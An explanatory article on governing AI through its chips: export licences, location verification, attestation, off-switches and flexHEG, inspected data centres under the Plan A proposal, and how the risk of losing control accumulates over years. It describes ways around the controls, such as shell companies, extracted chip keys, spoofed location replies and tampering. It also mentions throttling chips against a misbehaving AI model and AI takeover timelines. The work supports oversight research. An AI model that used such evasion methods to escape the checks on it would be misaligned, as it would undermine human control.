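# How Hardware-Based Control of AI Computing Could Be Lost, and Whether It Can Be Reversed

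## What it means to control computing hardware, and to lose that control

Hardware control of artificial intelligence is the attempt to govern AI through the chips it runs on. These AI chips are processors made for data centres to train and run large AI models, unlike the chips in phones and laptops. The controller, which may be a government, a group of governments, a company or an international body, knows where AI chips are, can limit what they do, and decides who gets new ones. Parts of this control already exist, mostly in United States export law and in the compliance programmes of Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips. The more ambitious parts exist only in proposals for treaties under which rival states would check on each other. Writers disagree about whether anyone could undo hardware control once it was in place, and they do not always mean the same thing by "undo".

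### Why AI depends on chips, and why chips are governable

A large AI model is a network of billions of adjustable numbers. Developers train it by passing huge quantities of text, images or other data through the network and adjusting the numbers slightly each time. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic, which AI chips do in parallel. Models improve predictably with more computing power and data, so developers have kept adding both. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) estimate that the computing power used in the largest training runs has grown more than fourfold a year over a decade. Training OpenAI's GPT-4 took roughly a million times as much computing power as training the first GPT model of 2018. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues write that a frontier developer typically trains on more than 100,000 H100s.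 The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip that analysts use as a standard unit, counting chips of different kinds in "H100-equivalents". The chips also need very fast links because they exchange partial results throughout the training run.

This dependence gives governments a way to intervene in AI development. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) names four properties that make computing power well suited to this. It is detectable because thousands of chips in one place need a large building and a great deal of electricity. It is excludable because chips are physical objects that a seller can refuse to hand over. It is quantifiable because inspectors can count chips and calculate how many operations they perform. Finally, very few firms make the chips. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC of Taiwan fabricates them, and ASML of the Netherlands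 supplies the machines that print their finest patterns.

Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to control than chips. Anyone with a copy can make another at almost no cost and still have the original, and no authority can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. AI chips are also a tiny share of all chips, so rules aimed at them can leave nearly everyone else alone. O'Gara and colleagues cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced as of 2023.

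All four properties are matters of degree and can weaken. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed for a given capability, and that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines scattered across continents, using ordinary internet connections. If that method comes to work for frontier models, a large, conspicuous building will no longer be a reliable sign of frontier training. O'Gara and colleagues expect scattered training mainly to hinder attempts to verify what a cluster of chips is computing. It should affect location checks and licences less, because they work on individual chips.

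### The layers of control

Ansari sorts the proposals into 20 mechanisms: seven for monitoring computing, six for verifying what its owners claim about it, and seven for enforcing rules. Each is rated on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a production system or functional prototype exists. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but lack a working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear way to be built. The ratings date from April 2026, and both the law and the products have changed since.

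| Layer | In use, December 2026 | Still only proposed | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export licences | US licences for AI chips, and since November for some rented computing power | Licences that the chip itself enforces | Currently deployable |
| Customer checks | Duties on US suppliers and foreign data centres | Pooled records across cloud companies | Near-term |
| Location verification | Nvidia software covering more than 100,000 chips | A legal duty on chipmakers; tamper-resistant hardware | Near-term in software; requires R&D in hardware |
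| Attestation | Proof that a recent Nvidia chip and its firmware are genuine | Proof of what a chip has computed, strong enough for rival states | Near-term for commercial uses; requires R&D for treaties |
| Off-switches | Commercial feature licences on some Intel products | Authorisations that AI chips need in order to run | Requires R&D |
| Inspected data centres | Nvidia's visits to customers; US audits | International inspectors with permanent cameras | Currently deployable |
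| Chip factories | Limits on chipmaking machines and on orders from unapproved designers | International oversight of all advanced production | Currently deployable in part; near-term for full production control |

Most of the mechanisms that work today rely on paperwork and observation. Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty between rivals would need most are the least mature.

Export licences are the oldest form of control. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and has widened the restrictions several times. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office in charge, extended them to rented computing power with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. As The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence for chips bound for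 any data centre worldwide that will give companies from China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100s. That is less than one per cent of the chips in a frontier training run.

Licensing depends on sellers knowing who their buyers are, so exporters check buyers against the Entity List, an official roster of blacklisted organisations. According to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, a smuggler can evade this check by setting up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it. In one reported case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips, installed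 them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. The November rule makes suppliers do more of the checking. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), they must ask whether a foreign data centre's own customers come from the restricted countries, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. A customer can still split its orders among several cloud companies so that none of them sees the total.

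Location verification tries to establish where a chip is by timing its replies, without having to trust the buyer. A server in a known place sends the chip a random challenge. The chip signs it with a private key, a secret number unique to that chip, and sends it back. The server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, and the signal has to travel both ways, so a reply that arrives after *t* milliseconds puts the chip at most 150 × *t* kilometres away. If a server in Frankfurt gets a reply in ten milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of Frankfurt and cannot be in Shanghai. Using several servers narrows the possible location to the area where their circles overlap.

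O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner gains little by delaying replies, because the regulator can treat any chip that might be in a forbidden country as if it were there. Replies that are faster than expected are a bigger problem. Regulators who want tighter estimates than the speed of light allows have to assume that replies travel over ordinary internet routes. An owner with a private fibre line or satellite link can reply faster than that and make a chip look closer than it is. Worse, an owner who extracts the chip's private key can load it onto a different chip in a permitted country, which then replies in its place.

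Nvidia has built a version of this. Before its release, TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional software that estimates a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" outside the United States, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use its monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips by Nvidia's count, reported in Business Standard's *Nvidia tightens AI chip export controls a day before Huang's testimony*. One frontier developer uses about that many for a single model. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) noted that Nvidia has not said when the requirement will start or how it will check chips' locations in audits, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia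 GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* found no stated penalty for operators who fail to comply. A bill in Congress would legally require chipmakers to track their products, but it has not become law.

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, its state or the software it runs. The H100 already supports it. Nvidia fuses keys into the chip at the factory, and the chip starts only with validly signed firmware and can then produce a signed report for an outside verifier. Fleet Intelligence builds on the same features and checks each chip's firmware against Nvidia-approved versions, as described in ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*. These checks establish that the chip is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not whether it ran a weather forecast or a forbidden training run last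 month. Ansari places proof of what a chip computed in the "requires R&D" tier.

An off-switch is a mechanism that stops a chip from working unless it holds a current authorisation. In one version, offline licensing, the authorisation is a small signed file that permits a set quantity of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, for example in clock cycles, and when the allowance runs out the chip shuts down or slows until its operator obtains a new licence. The issuer's signature prevents forgery, a rising serial number prevents an operator from reusing a licence, and a device number ties each licence to one chip. Later debate concerns how to harden such a design, but the present obstacle is time. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough of the new chips are in use. Legacy chips, made before anyone required such features, will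 keep running without them.

Every on-chip mechanism is vulnerable to tampering because the owner physically possesses the chip. Ansari argues that the right standard, modeled on nuclear inspections, is a tamper-evident chip, on which interference leaves a trace that an inspector can find afterwards. This is a lower standard than a tamper-proof chip, which would defeat any interference. A state laboratory could open and alter a single chip, but doing so for thousands would be implausibly expensive.

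Tamper evidence is useful only if someone checks it, and the most mature way to do that is low-tech inspection in person. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that inspectors could start at once by visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. The cameras matter because a smuggler can prepare for a single visit, as the Malaysian smuggler did. Governments would have to let foreign inspectors into some of their most sensitive buildings, however, and none of the international proposals that Ansari reviews has moved beyond early negotiation.

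The last layer of control is at the factories. Export restrictions already cover ASML's most advanced machines. Under the November rule, factories must also presume that an advanced processor ordered by a designer from China or certain other countries is an AI chip, unless the designer has US approval. Gaps remain. Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Bill Targets China's Access to U.S. Semiconductor Technology* (2026) reports that, according to supporters of a bill to tighten the equipment rules, Chinese firms could buy tools for older plants and then move them to advanced ones.

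### Three powers that can fail separately

The layers support three different powers: knowing where the chips are, limiting their use, and governing new supply. A controller can lose any one of these while keeping the others, at least in part. This has recently happened with the first two, and it could still happen with new supply.

A chip supplier can lose track of where its chips are and still control the supply of new ones. Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers* recounts a Bloomberg report that a data centre in Shanghai had servers with Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that the servers had first gone to a customer in Malaysia. Nvidia could still restrict supply, and it reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to Malaysia and three of its neighbours.

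Limits on use failed even without smuggling. Before November 2026, a Chinese company could rent time on Nvidia chips held legally in a data centre in a third country. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules, since nothing was shipped to the customer. Even a perfect register of every chip's location would not have prevented these rentals.

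A controller would lose its power over supply if someone outside its reach learned to make the chips. China is investing heavily to do that. Ansari reports that researchers disagree about its progress. Some place Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key equipment, while others see Chinese chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. If the more optimistic assessment is right, the United States would control a shrinking share of the world's computing power even if it had a working off-switch on every chip Nvidia ever sold.

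### Loss, release and recovery

Reversibility, the question whether anyone can undo hardware control, covers three events that have little in common.

Control is lost when the controller can no longer enforce its rules and did not choose to give up enforcement. The servers in Shanghai are a small case, and one diverted shipment does not end a control regime. Any claim that control "has been lost" needs to state how much computing power is out of reach, because 750 H100-equivalents is a much smaller loss than 100,000.

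Release happens when those entitled to lift the control do so on purpose. The United States did this with the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 framework that sorted countries into tiers for access to AI chips. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally rescinded it in November 2026. This was an easy release because nobody had ever enforced the rule. A harder case is a bribed official who unlocks the chips with a valid key. This counts as loss because the bribed official was not entitled to lift the control.

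Recovery means restoring control after a loss. The nearest recent example is the November rule, which reaches chips already installed abroad. Data centres that were serving restricted customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence if they want to continue. This is only loosely a recovery, because BIS is claiming a power over rented computing that it had earlier disclaimed. BIS cannot switch those chips off, but it can threaten operators who ignore the rule with restrictions on future exports, using its power over supply to regain a limit on use. The threat works only on operators who still want American chips, and only if BIS finds out who is renting from whom.

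A writer who calls hardware control reversible may therefore mean it as reassurance or as a warning. People who fear a permanent concentration of power want to know that the control can be released, while people counting on it to prevent a catastrophe worry about losing it and whether it could be recovered quickly enough. Releasing control can also create a problem of recovery later. A government can lift a licence requirement in a day, but when the next government restores it, the chips that buyers imported in the meantime will not come back.

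### What chips do when the controller falls silent

Whether chips stop or keep running when they can no longer get authorisation bears on all three events. If an attack destroyed the servers that issue authorisations, chips with offline licences would use up their remaining allowance and then stop, or drop to a fraction of their speed, which engineers call failing closed. Chips under Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence would fail open, meaning they would carry on as before, because the software only observes. Jacobs reported in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that the software cannot disable a chip. Nvidia designed it that way to answer fears of a hidden kill switch.

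Under a fail-open design, an attack on the controller leads directly to loss of control, because the chips keep computing and nobody is monitoring them. Under a fail-closed design, the attacker cannot use the chips, but neither can lawful users once they exhaust their last licence, and the size of that licence determines how long they have. If the attack also destroys every copy of the signing keys, even a government that wants to release the chips cannot authorise them to run.

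## The view that control will sooner or later be lost

Threats to hardware control persist even after the controller has survived them, because hackers try again, governments change, rivals quarrel, and smugglers find new routes. The controller has to withstand these threats every year, and a single failure is enough to lose control. Someone who thinks control is temporary therefore does not have to predict what will end it, only that the yearly risk will stay well above zero.

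Some of the people who take this view most seriously also want the control built. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, an American nonprofit that forecasts AI development, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI down, locate nearly all AI chips and inspect each other's data centres. Axios' *First look* (2026) summarised the aim as delaying superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, until 2040. The AI Futures Project recommends the deal but does not count on it to last.

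### The 50 per cent estimate

In a supplement to the scenario, one team member estimates a chance of about 50 per cent that such a deal will either dissolve or survive with its effectiveness badly impaired within ten years. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* gives the figure as roughly 48 per cent. One of the scenario's authors also puts the risk at 35 to 40 per cent within the first five years, split about equally between the two outcomes, with wide error bars. These figures are forecasters' judgements, because no government has ever run a deal of this kind and there is no record of failures from which to calculate a rate. They apply to a proposed international agreement, not to the export controls that the United States already enforces.

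The estimate matters a good deal to the choice between Plan A and its main alternative, Plan S, which would halt frontier AI development indefinitely. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that Plan A's proponents are sympathetic to Plan S and think it might even be better, but expect that even a well-run shutdown "would plausibly collapse within a decade or so". Safety researchers would have had only weaker models to study in the meantime, so the race would resume with less safety work done. Plan A lets AI advance under supervision so that the parties gain something from the deal even if it fails. Someone who thought a US–China agreement could last fifty years would have much less reason to prefer Plan A.

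### The arithmetic

If the chance of losing control is *p* each year, the chance of keeping it for *n* years is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A 50 per cent chance of breakdown within ten years corresponds to a yearly risk of about 6.7 per cent, because 0.933<sup>10</sup> is about 0.5. The deal would then have about a 93 per cent chance of surviving any single year, and it would probably appear to be working for most of the time it lasted.

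Small risks also add up across threats. Suppose, purely for illustration, that remote attack, war, insiders, domestic politics and hidden stockpiles each have an independent 1.5 per cent chance of ending control in a given year. The chance that control survives all five for a year is 0.985 to the fifth power, or about 92.7 per cent. Over ten years it falls to about 47 per cent, so the chance of losing control at least once is about 53 per cent.

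| Yearly risk of loss | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| 1.5% (one illustrative threat) | 14% | 26% | 36% |
| 6.7% (matches 50% in ten years) | 50% | 75% | 88% |
| 7.3% (five illustrative threats) | 53% | 78% | 90% |

The right-hand columns matter most for proposals meant to last longest. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict large-scale training, potentially for decades. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting thirty years, such an agreement would need a total yearly risk of failure of about 0.35 per cent. Split equally among five threats, that is about one chance in 1,400 per year for each. It is hard to see how anyone could show in advance that the risk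 of war or of a hostile election result was that low.

### Why the risk might not fade

Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped write Plan A, gives several reasons to doubt that a deal will settle down once it survives its early years, which a defender of control could argue are the dangerous ones. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), he calls the collapse of the deal the biggest risk of going too slowly, and takes arms control as the closest precedent. START and New START, the treaties limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, together held for a few decades. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023 amid tensions over Ukraine, and the treaty expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years before the United States left.

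Two cases cannot establish a failure rate, and these two suggest very different lifespans. They are more useful as evidence of how agreements end. Both ended because a government decided that it no longer wanted to take part, not because someone had defeated the inspectors' instruments, and better monitoring would not have changed that government's mind. Friedman argues that the same limit applies to Plan A. Monitoring can help establish whether a state has broken a rule, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep accepting the rule as technology, leaders and the balance of power change.

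Alexander describes two other pressures that grow with time. The first is hidden computing power. He expects inspectors to miss about 1.5 per cent of existing chips, and reports the project's calculation that a government secretly training on them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The second is more efficient training. As chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model that once needed a data centre the size of a city may need only the equipment of a university laboratory, and inspectors cannot watch every laboratory. He concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

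If training needed that little computing power, the controller's rules would stop preventing what they were written to prevent, even if it never lost control of the chips it was watching. In the discussion under the AI Futures Project's launch post, one commenter argued that researchers will probably discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, and that Plan A does nothing to stop them. Another called this overstated, since the plan includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. The disagreement is about how much future progress will still depend on scale. If most of it does, control could stay useful for longer.

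States may also leave lawfully. *Article XV*, the withdrawal clause of a draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the treaty unlimited duration but lets a state leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This is a release for the departing state, since it had the right to go, but the remaining states may find the effect hard to distinguish from a loss. To limit the damage, the draft requires the departing state to spend its notice year helping inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI, but a state leaving to build such AI has little reason to comply.

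### Disputes with no procedure for settling them

Plan A has a detailed answer to outright defection, called mutually assured compute destruction. Each side's newest chips would be kept within the other's reach, so that they would be destroyed if the deal collapsed. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan offers almost no way to handle disagreements short of defection.

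The critique uses an example from the scenario. In 2031 a Chinese company gets promising results on AI that keeps learning after its release. Chinese regulators consider the work acceptable. American regulators want it banned because safety assessments depend on testing a model before release, and a model that keeps learning may acquire untested abilities. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who shout, bargain and threaten until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban that also binds the United States. The scenario's general rule is that countries ban whatever a majority of them considers unsafe, with each country's view weighted by its bargaining power.

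According to the critique, this leaves out the main purpose of international agreements. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, for instance, exists so that rulings can differ from what the stronger party could have obtained by pressure. The gap would also be hard to fill. Neither Washington nor Beijing would accept a procedure that favoured the other, or want to give third countries the deciding vote. Both would also want to know how disputes would be settled before making their economies vulnerable to each other.

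One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. The author argued that open research combined with mutual vulnerability would still be a significant improvement on the present, in which governments muddle through case by case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would discourage governments from signing. Either side could also destroy the other's chips for reasons unrelated to AI safety. China might do so if it believed that its economy depended less on AI chips than the American economy did.

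The authors' reply is a reasonable case for trying the deal, since a fragile agreement may still be better than an unrestrained race. It does not show that the deal would last, because every serious dispute could end it. To take illustrative numbers again, if there were three such disputes a year and each had a 2 per cent chance of destroying the deal, disputes alone would produce a yearly risk of almost 6 per cent. That is nearly all of the 6.7 per cent yearly risk that the project's estimate implies.

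### Evidence has to pass through people

Officials have to interpret the evidence that verification produces. When a data centre's power use does not match its declared workload, someone has to judge whether this is a faulty meter or a sign of a secret project. Friedman lists what the parties would still have to trust in a system advertised as needing no trust, including the initial declarations of chips, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the standards of evidence. Plan A acknowledges the problem in its own failure scenarios, in which regulators defer to the companies they oversee and leaders approve safety arguments because they want to believe them.

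Honest officials would find this difficult too. Suppose, for illustration, that in any year there is a 2 per cent chance that a state is cheating on a large scale, that monitoring would detect the cheating 90 per cent of the time, and that a year without cheating has a 10 per cent chance of a false alarm. Then only about 16 per cent of alarms would be real. Officials who dismissed alarms would usually be right, and doing so would become a habit. Officials who ended the deal at the first alarm would have a nearly 12 per cent chance of ending it each year, mostly because of false alarms. Better instruments and follow-up inspections would improve these odds, but each inspection takes time and needs the suspected state's cooperation.

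*Is it Actually a Deal?* contrasts AI with nuclear deterrence. Radar stations can detect a missile launch, and each side knows that the other can detect one. No comparable system would detect a dangerous advance in AI. The warning would more likely come from a panel of experts who often disagree, and two governments could read its report in opposite ways. Because of this ambiguity, control could be lost through a false accusation as well as through undetected cheating.

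### How far the argument holds

The simple multiplication treats the threats as independent, but a war would bring cyberattacks, sabotage and pressure on insiders at once. If the five illustrative threats always struck in the same years, the combined yearly risk would be 1.5 per cent instead of 7.3, and the ten-year risk would be 14 per cent instead of 53. Independence is therefore close to the most pessimistic assumption if the figure for each threat is right. Those figures could be too low, however. An analyst who estimates the risk of sabotage by thinking about peacetime will underestimate it if most sabotage happens in wartime. Threats that arrive together also do more damage, because the controller may lose its monitoring, its staff and its political support in the same month.

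The yearly risk need not be constant either, and the project's own figures together suggest that it falls. A 35 to 40 per cent chance of failure within five years and a 48 per cent chance within ten imply a yearly risk of 8 to 10 per cent in the first five years and roughly 3 to 4 per cent in the next five. Eventual loss is certain only if the risk does not shrink fast enough. A risk that began at 6.7 per cent and halved every year would add up to about a 13 per cent chance of ever losing control.

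Uncertainty about the deal's quality has a similar effect. If the deal is equally likely to be sturdy, with a 1 per cent risk of failure each year, or flimsy, with a 21 per cent risk, the chance that it fails within ten years is again 50 per cent. But a deal that had lasted ten years would very probably be sturdy. The chance, measured from the start, of the deal lasting thirty years would be about 37 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent at a constant yearly risk of 6.7 per cent. A 50 per cent risk over ten years is therefore a poor guide to the risk in later decades. The growing pressures that Alexander describes could still weaken a sturdy deal, so surviving ten years would be encouraging but would not prove that the deal will last.

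Failures can also be partial. About half of the project's five-year risk comes from deals that are impaired but still exist. Plan A also accepts some partial loss from the start. Hamamoto reports that, in the scenario, each side ends the first year confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of the world's AI computing power. That is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, based on the scenario's figure of about 2,800 for 0.001 per cent. Plan A treats this as tolerable because the other 99 per cent would be under supervision and further ahead.

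Whether a single loss defeats the purpose of control also depends on what that purpose is. The US government has dropped chip rules and later written new ones, and a year's lapse in export controls lets chips through but leaves later controls useful. A lapse in a deal meant to prevent superintelligence could be final. Hamamoto reports an estimate by Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, that in an unrestrained race it would take about a year to get from AI that can fully automate coding to AI capable of taking over from humans. If that is right, governments that let such a deal collapse late in AI development would have about a year to restore it.

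## The view that control can be built to last

Someone who accepts that small yearly risks add up can still believe that hardware control could last. Engineers might bring some of those risks close to zero by building the rules into the chips. A controller that lost control anyway might regain it, because AI chips age quickly and only a few factories can make replacements.

Ma and Forzani (2026) note in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* that the supply chain exists today, but that most of the designs have not yet been built.

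### How an off-switch works

A chip that shuts down when it receives an "off" signal would be useless against a thief, who could run it in a shielded room with no internet connection. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a dead man's switch instead, like the pedal that a train driver must keep pressed. The chip runs only as long as permission keeps arriving:

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero. It generates a fresh random number, called a nonce, and the owner passes this on to the authority.
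2. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key that it keeps in its own secure storage.
3. The chip checks the signature against a matching public key in its circuits. If the signature is valid, the chip adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation uses up one unit of the allowance. At zero, the chip stops until a new licence arrives.

The nonce prevents an owner from using a licence twice, because each licence works for only one nonce and the chip will almost certainly never generate that nonce again. Petrie imagines a million chips, each with a thousand separate switches, each of which needs two licences a day for five years, or about 3.7 trillion licences in total. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible values, so the chance that a new one matches any earlier one is roughly one in 10<sup>26</sup>. (Petrie's own figure is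 ten times higher, apparently because of a multiplication error, but this makes no practical difference.) The chip checks licences with a public key, which cannot produce them, so an attacker who takes the chip apart finds no secret that could be used to forge licences.

Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so an operator who loses the connection has time to restore it or to carry nonces and licences back and forth on a storage device.

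### One switch or thousands

Petrie's earlier design put the switch in firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip's components. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two protections such a switch can use. One is a signature check on firmware, which chips like the H100 already perform, and the other is rollback protection, which stops a chip from returning to an older version. A manufacturer could therefore add an off-switch without designing a new chip, including to some chips already in use. But owners would have to install the update, and those who most wanted to escape control would refuse. A firmware switch also relies on a few existing security circuits, and an attacker who defeats them gains control of the whole chip.

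The embedded design, which Petrie published in September 2025, spreads thousands of small switches, called security blocks, across the chip. Each block generates its own nonces, checks its own licences and controls a small but essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data packets left or right. A chip that makes errors in many places produces useless output, so an attacker has to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. One block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need about 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100.

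This design removes attackers' usual advantage of needing to succeed only once. Suppose, for illustration, that a well-equipped laboratory can safely disable a block 99.9 per cent of the time. The chance of disabling 5,000 blocks without a mistake is 0.999 to the power of 5,000, or about 0.7 per cent, and the laboratory has to start again with every chip.

That calculation assumes that the blocks fail independently, but a flaw in the signature scheme would open all of them at once. Petrie's remedy is to mix designs on the same chip. Some blocks would use cryptography that resists quantum computers. Others would use no cryptography and rely instead on a long secret that the factory writes into the block and shares with the authority.

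Petrie also aims for less than permanent control. The main opponent in the paper is a private group with about a billion dollars that wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips in secret. The "ambitious" case is a state that works openly, with experts who may have helped design or manufacture the chips. The design is therefore most convincing against smugglers, but a treaty would have to hold against states, which have defeated chip security before.

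### Rules that can change

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware that enforces more detailed rules than an off-switch, which can only permit or forbid. In this design, called flexHEG, each AI chip sits in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data and instructions to and from the AI chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can report on the work in encrypted form and block anything that breaks the rules.

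For example, an agreement might limit the number of operations used to train a model. The guarantee processors in a data centre count the operations that their chips perform and exchange signed totals. Together they can produce a verified statement that the training stayed below the limit, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer built the model. If the rules require enforcement, the processors block training beyond the limit.

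The enclosure protects all this from the chip's owner. If its sensors detect tampering, a separate circuit wipes the keys that the chip uses to sign its reports. The circuit can also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne explain that only promises about future use need this destructive response, while a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verifying past use. But evidence of tampering does not deter a state that has decided to break its promises openly.

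The most important feature for durability is that the rules are software, which an agreed group can update. That group could be anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. The guarantee processor could require an update every three months, for example, and block the chip if none came. The parties could then lower a training limit as algorithms improved, without replacing any chips, and technical progress would be less likely to make an agreement fail. Much of the risk would shift to whoever approves the updates, so most proposals split that authority among several key-holders.

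| | Firmware switch | Embedded security blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it enforces | Permission to run | Permission to run | Detailed rules, such as a training limit |
| Where it sits | Existing security hardware | Thousands of circuits across the chip | A second processor in a sealed enclosure |
| Chips already in use | Some, if owners install the update | None | Some, if engineers can retrofit them |
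| Main weakness | A few points of failure | Flaws that all the blocks share | Complexity; owners may detach retrofitted parts |

A controller might hesitate to use a switch that stops everything on a chip, including harmless work. Ma and Forzani propose slowing chips down instead. They simulated an Nvidia A100, an older data-centre chip, and found that cutting parts of its memory system to an eighth of normal reduced its performance on AI tasks by up to 80 per cent. They have a misbehaving AI model in mind, but the method would also suit disputes between governments, because it would give the parties to Plan A a response short of destroying each other's chips.

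### Plan A's inspected data centres

Plan A combines an off-switch with inspection. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, lists its rules. Chip factories, buyers and data centres would register with the government and submit to inspections, and buyers would need permission to resell. Data centres would have to be very secure against cyberattack. Those that train AI would also have to publish basic facts, such as the size of their training runs, and be able to prove that they are running the code they claim to run. Eventually, cryptographic software would let either the United States or China halt the chips at any time. Until that software was ready, the two countries would rely on cruder kill switches.

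One way to let either government stop the chips is to require every chip to have a current licence from both. Neither government could then quietly withdraw its own chips from the deal, because the other would stop signing their licences. But each could also halt the other's AI industry, by mistake or to gain an advantage.

*Introducing Plan A* calls the sites "whitesites". The two countries would first have to find existing chips and move them there, which would be a large task. Each side's auditors would then check that the monitoring equipment in the other's whitesites was intact, while auditors at the factories made sure that new chips went nowhere else. Alexander expects the monitoring technology to take one or two years to develop. The critique *Is it Actually a Deal?* says it would include optical taps that let governments read the work passing through the chips, and objects that governments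 could watch almost anything because most of the economy would run on those chips. Even if the monitoring worked perfectly, voters might come to see it as a reason to end the deal.

Alexander thinks the rules would be cheap enough to last. He guesses that they would add a few per cent to the price of AI chips, while the price of a given amount of computing is falling by about 30 per cent a year. He compares them to American rules for medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register and be inspected. He also points out that the US government imposed comparable checks on chipmakers and their customers in January 2026, as part of a plan to sell certain chips to China, and that hardly anyone noticed. The comparison with medicines shows that such rules can be routine within one country. It is weaker evidence that they could be routine under a treaty, because lax control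 of medicines doesn't give a foreign power a military advantage, as lax control of AI chips could.

*Plan A by AI 2040*, a largely favourable review, suggests why the risk of the deal collapsing might fall over time. The scenario it reviews forecasts reliable lie detectors for both people and AI systems. Once these worked, a leader who wanted to cheat would need an excuse for refusing the test. The reviewer thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that they will be reliable in time. In the scenario, however, lie detectors for AI systems become reliable only in 2037, so the deal would have to survive its early years without them.

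### Recovery through the factories

Suppose a thief steals a signing key and frees a million chips. A controller that still governs the factories can build a new key into the next generation and sell it only to buyers who accept the rules. This may be the only remedy in Petrie's embedded design, because the public key is part of the circuit and nobody can change it after manufacture. Petrie would give each batch of chips a different key so that a theft would free only one batch. The freed chips would keep running, but they would age, and anyone who wanted better ones would have to buy them from the controller.

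The threat to withhold new chips is serious because so few firms can make them. The notes to the draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website estimate that TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and that only two or three plants support the manufacturing process behind most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need in large amounts. The notes suggest monitoring memory production, chip fabrication, packaging, testing and server assembly. A secret producer would have to replicate each stage or evade the monitoring there.

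The draft treaty is stricter about chipmaking machines than about chips. Parties could normally buy chips from one another, but they could not presume that purchases of the machines would be approved. A chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can supply a country with chips for much longer. The drafters particularly fear that a state could join, build up its own chip industry under the treaty's protection, and then withdraw.

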